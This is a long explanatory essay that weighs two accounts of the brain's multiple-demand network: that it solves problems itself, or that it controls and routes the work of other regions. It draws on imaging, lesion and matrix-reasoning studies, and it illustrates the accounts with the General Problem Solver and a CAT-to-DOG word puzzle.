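# Does the brain's multiple-demand network solve problems itself, or does it control and route the work of other regions?

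## The multiple-demand network and the two readings of it

The multiple-demand (MD) network is a set of regions in the frontal, parietal and posterior temporal lobes of the human brain whose activity rises with many kinds of mental difficulty. It rises when people hold eight digits in mind instead of four, do harder sums, suppress a habitual response or work on an unfamiliar puzzle. Other parts of the cortex respond to a much narrower range of things. One patch of visual cortex responds mainly to faces, for example, and a group of regions, usually in the left hemisphere, responds mainly to language.

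Neuroscientists disagree about what the network contributes to all these tasks. The problem-solving reading is that MD cortex itself generates and evaluates candidate solutions. The control-and-routing reading is that MD cortex sets the rules of the task, directs attention and controls the flow of information, while other regions compute the solution. Both readings predict more activity when a task gets harder, so the increase in activity that defines the network is not evidence for one over the other.

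### Finding and mapping the network

In 2000 John Duncan and Adrian Owen reviewed a decade of brain-imaging work on the frontal lobes in *Common regions of the human frontal lobe recruited by diverse cognitive demands*. They collected the locations of peak activity from studies of perception, response selection, working memory, episodic memory and problem solving. The peaks for these different demands clustered in the same few places, on the middle of the lateral surface and in the dorsal anterior cingulate on the inner surface, while much of the remaining frontal cortex hardly responded. If each demand had its own piece of frontal cortex, the peaks should have separated by demand.

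The review pooled activation peaks from different people, whose brains differ in layout. Two tasks could activate separate patches in every person, and averaging the maps would still blur them into one shared region. To avoid this problem, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, looked for overlap within individual brains. Forty people read sentences and strings of pronounceable nonwords, and after each sequence judged whether a probe item had appeared in it. The nonwords were harder. In each person, the researchers marked out the frontal and parietal regions that responded more to nonwords than to sentences, then measured how those regions responded to six other tasks, with 13 to 16 people on each. These tasks covered arithmetic, memory for locations, memory for digit names and three kinds of response conflict,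 including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour.

Most of the 18 regions responded more to the harder version in at least six of the seven tasks. The exceptions were the most anterior part of lateral prefrontal cortex and the left anterior cingulate, which did so in fewer tasks. So the tasks activate overlapping regions, at least at the resolution of a scanner.

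The network also has sharp boundaries. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found language-selective and domain-general cortex within a region that textbooks often treat as one unit. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* reports a similar result. A frontal control region responded to a heavier memory load whether people were remembering letters, faces, scenes or words, while the neighbouring language-related region showed almost no effect of load, even for words.

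Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, then drew a finer map. They used scans of 449 adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data, and divided each person's cortex into 360 areas, or parcels, on the basis of thickness, myelin content, connectivity and response to tasks. Three comparisons served to pick out MD areas:

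- In working memory, people looked for a picture that matched the one two places back, as against a target picture fixed in advance.
- In relational reasoning, people judged whether two pairs of objects differed along the same dimension, as against matching one object to another on a named dimension.
- In arithmetic, people solved spoken sums, as against listening to short stories and answering a question about each.

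The arithmetic comparison is a less pure test of difficulty than the other two because sums and stories differ in content as well as effort. It is still useful because it is auditory. Earlier studies often found activity near the border of the temporal and occipital lobes, which could be explained as extra visual processing. Here, two posterior temporal areas also responded to spoken sums, which makes that explanation less likely.

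Twenty-seven areas in each hemisphere passed all three tests. Assem and colleagues call ten of them the core: five on the lateral frontal surface, three in parietal cortex, one in the anterior insula and one on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Seven of the ten exceeded the average response of all 27 areas in all three comparisons, and the other three did so in two comparisons. The remaining 17 areas form a penumbra around the core, with weaker activity and connections. When the researchers repeated the analysis in two independent groups of 210 people, they recovered 24 and 25 of the 27 areas.

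Some dorsal parietal areas responded relatively more to arithmetic, some dorsal frontal areas to working memory, and a cluster near the frontal pole to reasoning. These differences were modest but very stable, with the profile of activity for a given task correlating above 0.98 between the two groups. Assem and colleagues interpret the differences as a sign that each area has its own connections to the rest of the brain, and so its own access to information. But they could equally mean that the areas perform different operations.

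The same territory has several other names, including "task-positive network", "cognitive control network" and "fronto-parietal attention network" (Fedorenko, 2014, *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*). The frontoparietal control network is closely related, but researchers define it by regions whose activity rises and falls together while people rest in the scanner. It contains all ten core MD areas and some areas outside the MD network, eight in the left hemisphere and four in the right on the map that Assem and colleagues used. The cingulo-opercular network lies around the insula and on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and earlier work had assigned much of that territory to it as a block. On the finer map, specific areas there group with the MD core, while their immediate neighbours and four penumbra areas belong to the cingulo-opercular network.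 Results about the frontoparietal network therefore apply fairly directly to the MD core, but results about the cingulo-opercular network need more careful interpretation.

### Fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems. Psychologists usually measure it with tests such as matrix reasoning, in which a person picks the pattern that completes a grid. The scores predict success in many other tasks, in the laboratory and outside it, according to the description of Duncan's research programme at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. The tests also produce strong MD activity, and in neurological patients damage to MD cortex predicts a loss of fluid intelligence.

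These findings give the problem-solving reading much of its appeal. If this cortex is active during tests of problem solving, and people do worse on the tests without it, then perhaps it solves the problems. But to solve a matrix item, a person has to notice that shape and shading vary separately, attend to one of them, work out its rule, keep the partial answer and go back for the other. Duncan's group thinks the difficulty lies in dividing the problem into these simpler steps, which it calls attentional episodes. A high score could then depend on organising the steps well, while other regions make the inference at each step.

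### What activity and decoding can show

Most of this evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells by several seconds. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small cube of tissue containing many thousands of cells. Experimenters nearly always subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another, such as an easier task from a harder one. If a region's signal is higher in the harder condition, the region is doing more of something, or doing it for longer. The comparison doesn't show what the region is doing or whether performance would suffer without it.

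Subtraction also hides whatever two conditions share. Assem and colleagues therefore compared the easy versions of the memory and reasoning tasks with periods in which people only looked at a cross. Nine of the ten core areas were more active during the easy tasks. In the easy memory task, people pressed one button for a picture announced at the start of the block and another for everything else, which requires almost no search through possible solutions. This result fits the control-and-routing reading somewhat better, although the comparison also picks up activity from ordinary looking and button-pressing, as the researchers stress.

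Decoding uses the pattern of activity across many voxels rather than the total. The experimenter trains a classifier on these patterns and tests whether it can identify the rule, stimulus or response in new data. Success shows that the pattern carries the information, but not that the brain uses it there. In *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024) scanned 37 people doing three tasks (working memory, task switching and stopping a response) with pictures of faces and buildings, and measured how much the activity patterns differed between conditions. Both the task and the type of picture were distinguishable in all 360 parcels, which is a good reason for caution, because successful decoding alone then doesn't set any region apart and only the differences in strength are informative. Those differences were large. MD regions separated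 the tasks strongly, while the type of picture was most distinguishable in visual cortex and in areas next to the MD core.

A region can also be active in every task without representing every task in one abstract format. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) found that these regions code a rule differently depending on whether it applies to sights or sounds. A negative result is also weak evidence, because cells with opposite preferences may lie in the same voxel and their signals may cancel out.

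A more basic objection is that hard trials take longer. The fMRI signal adds up activity over several seconds, so a region that works at the same intensity for longer will look more active. Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues (2009), in *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, reanalysed five datasets covering 252 people and tasks that ranged from working memory to rating emotional pictures. In lateral and medial frontal regions, the signal rose linearly with reaction time. Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, found the same rise in frontal and parietal cortex during a simple reaction-time task. Many of those regions also responded to conflict in a harder task, but the slope relating signal to reaction time did not differ between the two tasks, so the apparent response to conflict might have reflected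 longer trials.

Not every study finds this effect. Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict*, reported that activity related to conflict between eye movements was not sensitive to time on task. Some of the MD experiments also reduce the problem by matching the timing of what is shown. In the reading task of Fedorenko and colleagues, responses to nonwords came about 110 milliseconds later than responses to sentences, but the items appeared at the same fixed pace. In the reasoning task of Assem and colleagues, objects were on the screen for 14 of the 18 seconds in both hard and easy blocks. Neither design removes the problem, because participants may still spend more of that time thinking in the harder condition.

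Duration alone can't explain why activity in neighbouring language regions stays flat while the same person works on the same slow trial, so the response is still limited to certain regions. But the objection does weaken the inference from more activity on harder trials to more candidate solutions under evaluation, because sustained attention until the response would produce the same curve as a longer search.

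### What would count as a problem solver

"Solving a problem" is a loose phrase, and the dispute needs a tighter one. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon provided it in the late 1950s with the General Problem Solver, a computer program meant to imitate the way people reason through puzzles and proofs. The program works with states, which describe how things stand, and operators, which turn one state into another and may have conditions attached. Given a current state and a goal, it proceeds roughly as follows:

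1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick a difference and look up an operator that tends to reduce it.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and return to step 1 with the new state.
4. If they do not hold, set up a subgoal: reach a state in which they do. Then run the same procedure on the subgoal.
5. If a line of attack fails, go back and try another operator.

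Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. It is a form of search because the program produces candidate moves, evaluates them against a goal and keeps the ones that help. The procedure is general because its five steps stay the same, while the differences and operators are supplied separately for each kind of problem.

A controller selects which operation runs next. It can do this by a fixed rule, such as "after an error, try the next item on the list", without comparing the results of several options. A router determines which region's output reaches which other region. For example, it might let the shape of a word, but not the colour of its ink, reach the regions that store vocabulary. Control and routing belong together in one reading because both leave the production and evaluation of solutions to other parts of the brain. However, a controller is also searching if it chooses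 the next operation by working out where each option would lead.

### One puzzle on both readings

In one small word puzzle, the task is to turn CAT into DOG by changing one letter at a time, with an English word at every step. The states are three-letter strings, and an operator replaces one letter. The first step has 75 possible replacements (three positions, 25 other letters each), but only three of them, which give DAT, COT and CAG, bring the string closer to the goal.

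Suppose the solver starts from the left and tries to replace the C with a D. DAT is not a word, so the move is not allowed, and the solver needs a subgoal of changing another letter first to make the D possible. Replacing the A with an O gives COT, which is a word. Replacing the C with a D then gives DOT, and replacing the T with a G gives DOG.

| Step | Problem-solving reading | Control-and-routing reading |
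|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules and the goal in force | MD cortex | MD cortex |
| Recognise the letters | Visual regions | Visual regions |
| Find where CAT and DOG differ | MD cortex compares the two strings | Visual and letter regions, with attention directed by MD cortex |
| Produce a candidate such as COT | MD cortex | Language and memory regions, where CAT calls up similar words |
| Check that the candidate is a word | Language regions, at the request of the search | Language regions, after MD cortex routes the string to them |
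| Judge whether COT helps, and set the next subgoal | MD cortex | Memory and language regions settle on a promising word; MD cortex starts the next step |

The two readings have identical entries in two rows, and both have MD cortex active in two more. A scan of total activity during the puzzle would therefore look much the same whichever reading is right. The readings differ on which regions produce COT and which determine that it helps.

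Each reading could be true of only part of the process. MD cortex might choose the subgoal ("change the vowel first") while language regions supply and test the words, so that one level of search happens inside the network and another outside it. Similarly, in the General Problem Solver, knowledge of the particular problem came from outside the general procedure. Different MD areas might also have different roles, or the division of work might shift with practice, as people come to recall solutions they once had to search for.

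### Observations that would separate the readings

The cleanest experiment would keep the rules fixed and vary only the number of candidate solutions a person has to consider, as in word puzzles with few or many dead ends. If MD cortex carries out the search, its activity should rise with the number of candidates, even when the trials take equally long. The reverse experiment would change the rules and keep the response trivial. Strong MD activity when someone switches between easy tasks would favour the control reading, because the person has a new task to set up and almost nothing to search.

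The contents of the activity also matter, especially the candidates that a person considers and rejects. If COG and some measure of its closeness to the goal appeared in MD activity before COG appeared in language regions, that would be hard to explain by routing. The problem-solving reading would be hard to reconcile with COG appearing in language regions first and in MD cortex only after selection. fMRI is too slow to answer most questions about order, so this test needs electrode recordings.

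Another test is whether MD cortex takes part in all reasoning that requires search, whatever the material. If the network runs a general search process, it should, and a kind of reasoning that plainly required search but did not activate MD cortex would count heavily against the problem-solving reading. A task that is merely difficult is not enough for this test. Assem and colleagues point to studies in which very fine visual discriminations, limited by image quality, produced little MD activity, but such judgments involve little search and, on their account, little assembly of separate parts, so the result is consistent with both readings. Planning offers a sharper test because it requires a model of what each action leads to. If the brain runs that model in another structure, such as the hippocampus, and MD cortex only supplies the goal and receives the result, then a central part of problem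 solving happens outside the network.

Finally, the two readings predict different effects of help. Suppose a patient with damaged MD cortex and intact language fails the word puzzle. An assistant could then point to each letter in turn and repeat the rule before every move. If MD cortex mainly organises the task, this help should restore much of the patient's performance. If MD cortex carries out the search, the patient should still fail wherever a step leaves several words to choose from.

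## The case that the network solves problems itself

### How much computation the theories place in the network

Duncan's *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (2010) compared MD cortex activity with the structured problem solving of symbolic artificial intelligence, the tradition that began with programs such as the General Problem Solver. On his account, people reach a goal by assembling sub-tasks into a "mental program", and MD cortex defines and controls the parts of that program. He drew on single-cell recordings as well as fMRI. Activity in MD cortex mainly represents the content of the current operation, reorganises quickly when the focus of thought changes, and differs clearly between successive steps.

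Duncan compares MD cortex to the General Problem Solver. In this comparison, MD cortex would hold the goal, start the next sub-task and keep track of unfinished subgoals. The comparison doesn't specify which regions carry out the operators, such as retrieving a word or rotating a shape. Specialist regions could do this while MD cortex keeps the steps in order, so the comparison fits both readings. The problem-solving reading also requires that MD cortex pick the next sub-task by weighing several possibilities against the goal.

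A novel problem comes with no stored sequence of steps, and most of the things a person could try next lead nowhere. In the CAT to DOG puzzle, even someone with a large vocabulary has to work out that the vowel should change first. Some part of the brain must do this, and the multiple-demand network is the obvious candidate because it assembles the program. Language regions supply the words, but that doesn't weaken the argument much, since the General Problem Solver also took its operators from outside.

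Rex Jung and Richard Haier went further in 2007 with their parieto-frontal integration theory (P-FIT), based on a review of 37 brain-imaging studies. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) summarises the theory's stages. Parietal cortex turns sensory input into abstract, symbolic form. Parietal and frontal cortex then interact to generate hypotheses and solve the problem. Once the best solution emerges, the anterior cingulate selects the response and inhibits the alternatives. This sequence is a search for a solution, and most of it takes place in regions that overlap with the MD network, although Jung and Haier also include occipital and temporal regions.

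In a later modification of P-FIT, the frontal lobes carry out executive processes that apply to any material, while posterior areas, including the parietal lobes, handle spatial, object and verbal information. This version gives less support to the view that the network solves problems itself, because the parietal part of the MD network would do specialist work and the frontal part might only control it.

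### Brain damage and the loss of fluid intelligence

Most of the support for P-FIT came from scans of healthy people, so testing causation requires patients with brain damage. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others studied 80 people with focal damage to the cortex and found that damage to MD regions, but not damage elsewhere, predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. However, frontal MD areas lie right beside language areas, so a lesion to one often damages both, and the loss might have come from impaired language.

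In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, went back to the same 80 patients to separate the two. They made an MD map from scans of 63 healthy people who remembered four or eight locations in a grid, and a language map from 220 people who read sentences and lists of pseudowords. Each voxel in a map carries the proportion of people who responded there. The researchers then laid every patient's lesion over each map and added up the proportions:

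MD-weighted lesion volume = sum, over all damaged voxels, of (proportion of healthy people with an MD response in the voxel × volume of the voxel)

Damage to a cubic centimetre where half of healthy people show an MD response therefore counts as half a cubic centimetre. To measure how far each patient's score had fallen, the researchers estimated the score before the damage from age and a reading test, using a formula fitted to 33 healthy controls. They compared this estimate with the patient's actual score on two sets of timed puzzles, one with geometrical figures and one with letter groups.

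Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand (MD) network had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.304), while language damage was unrelated to the loss (r = 0.043). Adjusting for language damage barely changed the first correlation (r = −0.303). The result also held among the 46 patients with left-hemisphere lesions, where language damage should matter most. Verbal fluency, the ability to list words that begin with a given letter, showed the opposite pattern after adjustment for fluid intelligence. Language damage predicted worse fluency (r = −0.275), but MD damage did not (r = 0.171, not significant). If large lesions made people worse at everything, both kinds of damage should have predicted both losses.

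The correlation with MD damage is modest. It accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in loss between patients, and some of the remaining variation must come from error in the estimates of their earlier scores. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with overt aphasia, an obvious loss of language after brain damage, so the sample lacked the patients most likely to show an effect of language on reasoning. They partly address this by citing other work in which people with severe aphasia kept many forms of complex thought. The later study used the same patients as the 2010 study, so it refines the earlier result but doesn't replicate it.

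Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, implicated similar areas in a separate sample of 241 patients. They derived a score for g, the general factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Lower g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas, including the frontal pole, and to the white-matter tracts that connect distant regions. However, g covers more than fluid intelligence. The tract damage is also weak evidence that the network solves problems itself, because cutting connections would harm a network that routes work at least as much as one that solves problems.

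Cipolotti and colleagues tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, along with 165 healthy people. Everyone took the 12 items in the first set of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard matrix-reasoning test.

| Group | People | Mean score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 165 | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.49 |
| Left non-frontal damage | 39 | 8.00 |
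| Right non-frontal damage | 42 | 8.14 |

Patients with right frontal damage scored below the controls by about 0.9 of the controls' standard deviation, and patients with left frontal damage by about 0.4. Neither non-frontal group differed reliably from the controls, which is a problem for any theory that gives parietal cortex an essential part in reasoning. Woolgar and others (2010) had found a strong correlation between MD damage and loss among parietal patients (r = −0.65), but Cipolotti and colleagues counted only nine such patients in that sample. Among 20 parietal patients of their own, they found almost no correlation (r = −0.063).

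Cipolotti and colleagues also found no significant effect of MD damage as such, whether they compared patients with and without it or looked at its extent. This null result is weaker than it looks, partly because the comparison group was small, with only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans having no MD damage. The study also measured extent as the percentage of each lesion that fell inside the MD network. On this measure, a tiny lesion wholly within the network scores 100 per cent, while a huge lesion that destroys far more MD tissue may score 40. Woolgar and colleagues had measured the amount of MD tissue lost, which is more relevant. When Cipolotti and colleagues divided the MD map into its separate pieces, damage to one piece in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. They conclude that their findings don't support the idea of the MD network as the seat of fluid intelligence,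 but don't exclude it.

The difference between left and right is a further difficulty. In an earlier and smaller study, the same group had found that only right frontal damage significantly impaired Raven's matrices, and only left frontal damage impaired a verbal reasoning test. Even within the matrices, the gap between left and right was nearly three times as large on items of medium difficulty as on the hardest ones. In the three medium items responsible for the gap, a person can see a pattern progress across the grid. Excluding items that nearly everyone solved, the gap was smallest on three items that required adding or subtracting elements. Twelve items are too few for firm conclusions, but if one search process handled every kind of problem, the effect of damaging it should not depend so much on the material. A defender of the problem-solving reading could reply that both hemispheres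 run the same search process on different inputs, but would then have to give up the idea that it happens in a single place.

### From a lost ability to the work of a region

The argument from lesions to the problem-solving reading has several steps:

1. Damage to MD cortex lowers scores on novel problems, and damage to language regions does not.
2. MD cortex therefore does something that novel problems require and that other regions cannot fully replace.
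3. Beyond perception, memory and knowledge, novel problems require someone to produce candidate solutions and judge them.
4. MD cortex therefore produces and judges candidate solutions.

The lesion studies give moderate support to the first two steps. The third has a gap, because solving a novel problem also requires dividing the work into parts. A patient who could no longer do that would pick the wrong answer, and so would a patient who could no longer compare candidate answers, so the test can't distinguish between the two impairments.

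Some of what goes wrong in these patients does look like a loss of control. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes how people with major frontal damage often show goal neglect, in which they break a rule that they understand and can state. These patients have little to search for, since they already know what to do. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a related finding. The errors that go with low fluid intelligence increase with the number of rules in a task, and extra rules can cause errors even when people know that those rules don't apply to the current trial. Irrelevant rules add no candidate solutions, but people still have to ignore them.

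Other evidence that the network is a controller is harder to interpret. In *Testing a Cognitive Control Model of Human Intelligence*, Chen, Spagna and colleagues (2019) found a strong association between cognitive control and fluid intelligence in 88 students. In one of their control tasks, five arrows appeared for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, and the student reported which way most of them pointed. Chen and colleagues model this as a small search, in which the person keeps sampling three arrows at random until all three agree. When the arrows split three to two, only one of the ten possible trios agrees, so the person needs ten samples on average. If that model is right, the task measures the speed of generating and testing candidates as well as control, so its correlation with fluid intelligence can't favour either account.

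Frontal damage can also impair control in ways that lower fluid intelligence doesn't fully explain. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients* (Chan, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) compared frontal patients with healthy people. The patients were 0.46 standard deviations worse on a test of fluid intelligence, 0.69 worse on the Stroop task and 1.30 worse on verbal fluency. The last two deficits remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. Frontal damage therefore disrupts some forms of control that fluid intelligence tests don't measure, which is evidence against treating fluid intelligence as another name for frontal control. The tests may still depend on a different form of control, such as dividing a problem into parts.

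A more decisive experiment would use matrices, deductions or lines of computer code, and vary the number of rules and the number of candidates independently. It would compare patients with MD damage to patients with equally large lesions elsewhere. If the MD patients have lost a controller, their deficit should grow with the number of rules. If they have lost the search itself, it should grow with the number of candidates, even when only one rule applies and nothing irrelevant is in view. The total scores in the lesion studies can't separate these effects. Planning puzzles such as the Tower of London can't either, because they involve both demands at once.

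### Predicting intelligence from the whole brain

A different objection is that intelligence may not belong to one network. Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026), in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, tested network neuroscience theory, which holds that general intelligence (g) arises from the organisation of the whole brain. They combined maps of white-matter connections with resting fMRI from 831 adults in the Human Connectome Project. Higher g was associated with features spread over many networks, including weak long-range connections and a "small-world" layout, in which neighbouring regions form tight clusters linked by short paths. It was also associated with regions high in modal control, the capacity to push the brain into activity states it rarely reaches by itself.

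Petrova's (2026) news report on the study, *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, adds that the researchers checked their findings in 145 people from another project, and that models of the whole brain predicted g better than models of single networks. *Study: Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence* (University of Illinois, 2022) describes a similar result from an earlier study. Evan Anderson, Aron Barbey and colleagues tested 297 undergraduates, scanned them at rest, and compared five theories of how the brain gives rise to intelligence. Network neuroscience theory predicted intelligence best. Barbey is also the senior author of the 2026 study, so confirmation from another group would be valuable.

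These results count against the claim that differences in intelligence are differences in MD cortex alone, but they are much weaker evidence about what MD cortex does during a problem. Two people with identical search processes could still get different scores because one of them sees fine detail better or holds more in memory, and a model of the whole brain can pick up all such differences. The participants were also scanned at rest, not while solving problems. The predictive information is also unevenly spread across the brain. In another analysis of Human Connectome Project data, *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, the best predictors of intelligence were connections of the frontoparietal system and the default mode network, a set of regions that are typically more active when people rest or turn their attention inward.

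Thiele and colleagues avoided the problem of resting scans by recording brain activity while people worked on Raven's matrices. In *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* (2025), Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues divided the cortex of 67 people into 200 regions and calculated two measures for each. The first was the total strength of a region's connections, which had no significant relation to test scores. The second was the participation coefficient, which reflects how evenly those connections spread over seven large networks:

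participation coefficient = 1 − sum, over the seven networks, of (the region's connection strength to that network ÷ its total connection strength)²

A region's participation coefficient is 0 if all its connections lead to one network and about 0.86 if they are divided equally among the seven. People who scored higher on the matrices had higher participation coefficients in four regions (correlations between 0.41 and 0.48), two in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex near the midline and two where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The link between participation coefficients and test scores was stronger in the frontal and parietal regions included in P-FIT than in the rest of the cortex (p = 0.002).

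So the result partly supports P-FIT, but all four regions belong to the default mode network, and high scorers stood out for how widely these regions connected to other systems. The sample was small, and Thiele and colleagues had no second sample to repeat the analysis in. They had also removed the activity evoked by the task before calculating the connections, which is standard practice but means that the measure does not show how strongly the task activated each region. We would expect wide connections if success depends on getting information to the right place. But a general search process would need them too, because it would have to draw its candidates from visual, verbal and memory regions.

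## The case that it assembles tasks into attentional episodes

Duncan's comparison with the General Problem Solver covers how MD cortex might keep the steps of a task in order, but not what happens within each step, which is the focus of his later work. In *The Structure of Cognition*, Duncan (2013) argues that people solve a complex problem in a series of attentional episodes, each of which solves a simpler subproblem, and that MD regions have a core role in assembling each episode. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2018), *Attentional episodes and cognitive control*, he gives the example of booking a flight to Japan, which people do in smaller parts, such as logging on to a computer and then searching for flights.

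Assembling an episode involves selecting information and binding it together, which Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara (2020) call focus and integration in *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity*. Someone who subtracts 3 from 8 has to attend to those two numbers, ignore any others on the page, and know which number to take from which to get the right answer. Duncan and colleagues think the layout of the MD network suits this work, because areas with access to different kinds of information are strongly connected and could combine what they receive. They describe this as a broad outline, and the findings in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions* complicate it.

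### One matrix item as a series of episodes

In the simplest matrix items, four cells form a square and the bottom right cell is empty. The solver works out how the top left cell (A) relates to the top right cell (B), then applies the same relation to the bottom left cell (C) to produce the missing cell (D). Suppose that every cell contains a small circle with a shape on top, a dot to its left and a tail underneath. The solver can then work through the item in three episodes:

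| Episode | A | B | Relation | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape on top | Square | Square | No change | Triangle | Triangle |
| Dot on the left | Black | White | Black becomes white | Black | White |
| Tail underneath | Straight | Straight | No change | Curly | Curly |

In the first episode, the solver attends to the shape on top and ignores the dot and the tail. The square in A is the starting point, the square in B is the result, and the triangle in C is the shape to which the solver must apply the same relation. Once each shape has its role, little remains to work out. The shape doesn't change in the top row, so it shouldn't change in the bottom row. The solver draws a triangle, stops thinking about the shape and moves on to the dot.

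Both parts of the process can go wrong. If the solver also attends to the dot during the first episode, they may decide that the top shape should change too and draw a square. A solver who selects the right feature but copies it from B instead of C will also draw a square. Neither solver has trouble with the idea of "no change".

### Splitting the problem in advance

*Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a failure to divide the problem explains poor scores on such items. Adults solved three-feature problems in two formats. The combined format was an ordinary two-by-two matrix. The separated format gave each feature its own small matrix, so the problem was already divided. In both formats, people drew the answer in a box instead of choosing it from a list, so they could finish one feature and forget about it, which reduced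 the load on working memory. One experiment also had no time limit, to rule out slow thinking as the cause of errors.

Adults with low fluid intelligence still did poorly on the combined items, but most of their errors disappeared in the separated format. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, also reports that scores on the modified test correlated strongly with scores on the Culture Fair, a standard test of fluid intelligence. So the people who struggled with the combined items were largely those who do badly on ordinary tests, and they could solve the parts when someone else divided the problem for them.

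The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021) concludes that standard tests of fluid intelligence measure the ability to organise a problem into separate, easily solved parts. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers built items that are trivial once divided, whereas some items in standard tests have rules that are hard to discover even for someone looking at the right feature. The experiment shows that failing to divide a problem is enough to produce errors, but not how many errors on a standard test have this cause. The gain was also larger among people with low fluid intelligence partly because people who already solve most of the combined items have little room to improve.

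O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10. Each child solved ten three-feature items in each format with no time limit and received credit for every correct feature.

| Measure | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of features correct | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| "Wrong alternative" errors, out of 30 features | 7.8 | 1.7 |
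| Seconds before starting to draw | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Variation in scores explained by fluid reasoning | 16% | 14% |

A "wrong alternative" is a version of the feature that appears elsewhere in the matrix but is not the answer, like the square in the example above. Both adults and children made this error more often than any other, in both formats. We would expect it when someone selects the wrong contents or puts them in the wrong roles.

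The last row of the table is less favourable to Duncan's account. If fluid intelligence were mainly the ability to divide problems, it should matter less once the experimenter has divided them. Among the children it mattered about as much as before, even though many had near-perfect scores, which usually weakens a correlation. Children with low fluid reasoning also gained no more from the separated format than the others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that all children of this age, like adults with low fluid intelligence, struggle to divide problems spontaneously. That could explain why everyone gained equally, but not why the better reasoners still did better in the separated format.

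The errors are easier to explain if people couldn't keep their attention on one feature while the others were in view. A defender of the problem-solving reading could instead say that separation helps because it makes searching easier. If each of three features has two versions, the undivided item has eight possible answers (2 × 2 × 2), while the divided item needs only three choices between two versions, and this advantage grows quickly with the number of features. But someone with unlimited time could check all eight answers.

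The instructions given to the children support this explanation. The experimenter first worked through two-feature examples with each child, one feature at a time, and then asked the child to solve the three-feature puzzles the same way. The children had seen how to divide a combined item, yet they still got 44 per cent of the features wrong. Doing the separated items first didn't improve children's or adults' later performance on the combined ones. However, the separated layout may also have helped in other ways, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two formats may differ in their demands on working memory and speed.

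### Finding the rule and managing the goals

Ordinary matrix tests list possible answers, and people use the list in two ways. Some work out the missing figure and then look for it in the list, which is called constructive matching. Others compare the listed answers with the matrix and discard the ones that don't fit. This strategy, called response elimination, is closer to a search through candidate answers, and children who rely on it do worse. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* adds that tests measure fluid intelligence better when the listed answers are hard to tell apart, or when people have to construct the answer themselves. So the tests don't mainly measure skill in comparing candidate answers. People who construct an answer may still search, though, because they have to find the rule first.

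In 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell examined this earlier stage by writing two computer programs that solved items from Raven's matrices. One performed about as well as a typical student in their study, and the other about as well as the best students. Both programs compared figures, looked for rules that related them and used those rules to produce the missing figure. The better program could find more abstract rules, and it had a component that set and tracked goals, which helped with items that combined several rules.

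The goal component does much the same job that Duncan assigns to MD cortex, so the simulations partly support the idea that organising the work separates good solvers from average ones. The support is only partial because finding an abstract rule is part of solving the subproblem rather than organising the work. The researchers also gave both programs symbolic descriptions of the figures, so the programs never had to pick out a feature from a cluttered picture, which is what people seem to find hard in the combined format. A program can show that a certain combination of abilities is sufficient to solve the items, but it can't show that people solve them that way, or where in the brain they do it.

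### Rules that people know but do not follow

Goal neglect shows control more clearly, because people fail to follow a rule they already know. *Binet's Error* describes Duncan's original test. Pairs of letters and digits appear in rapid succession, and people have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits and change sides when they see a certain cue. They often fail to change sides, even though the experimenter has checked beforehand that they understand and remember the instructions.

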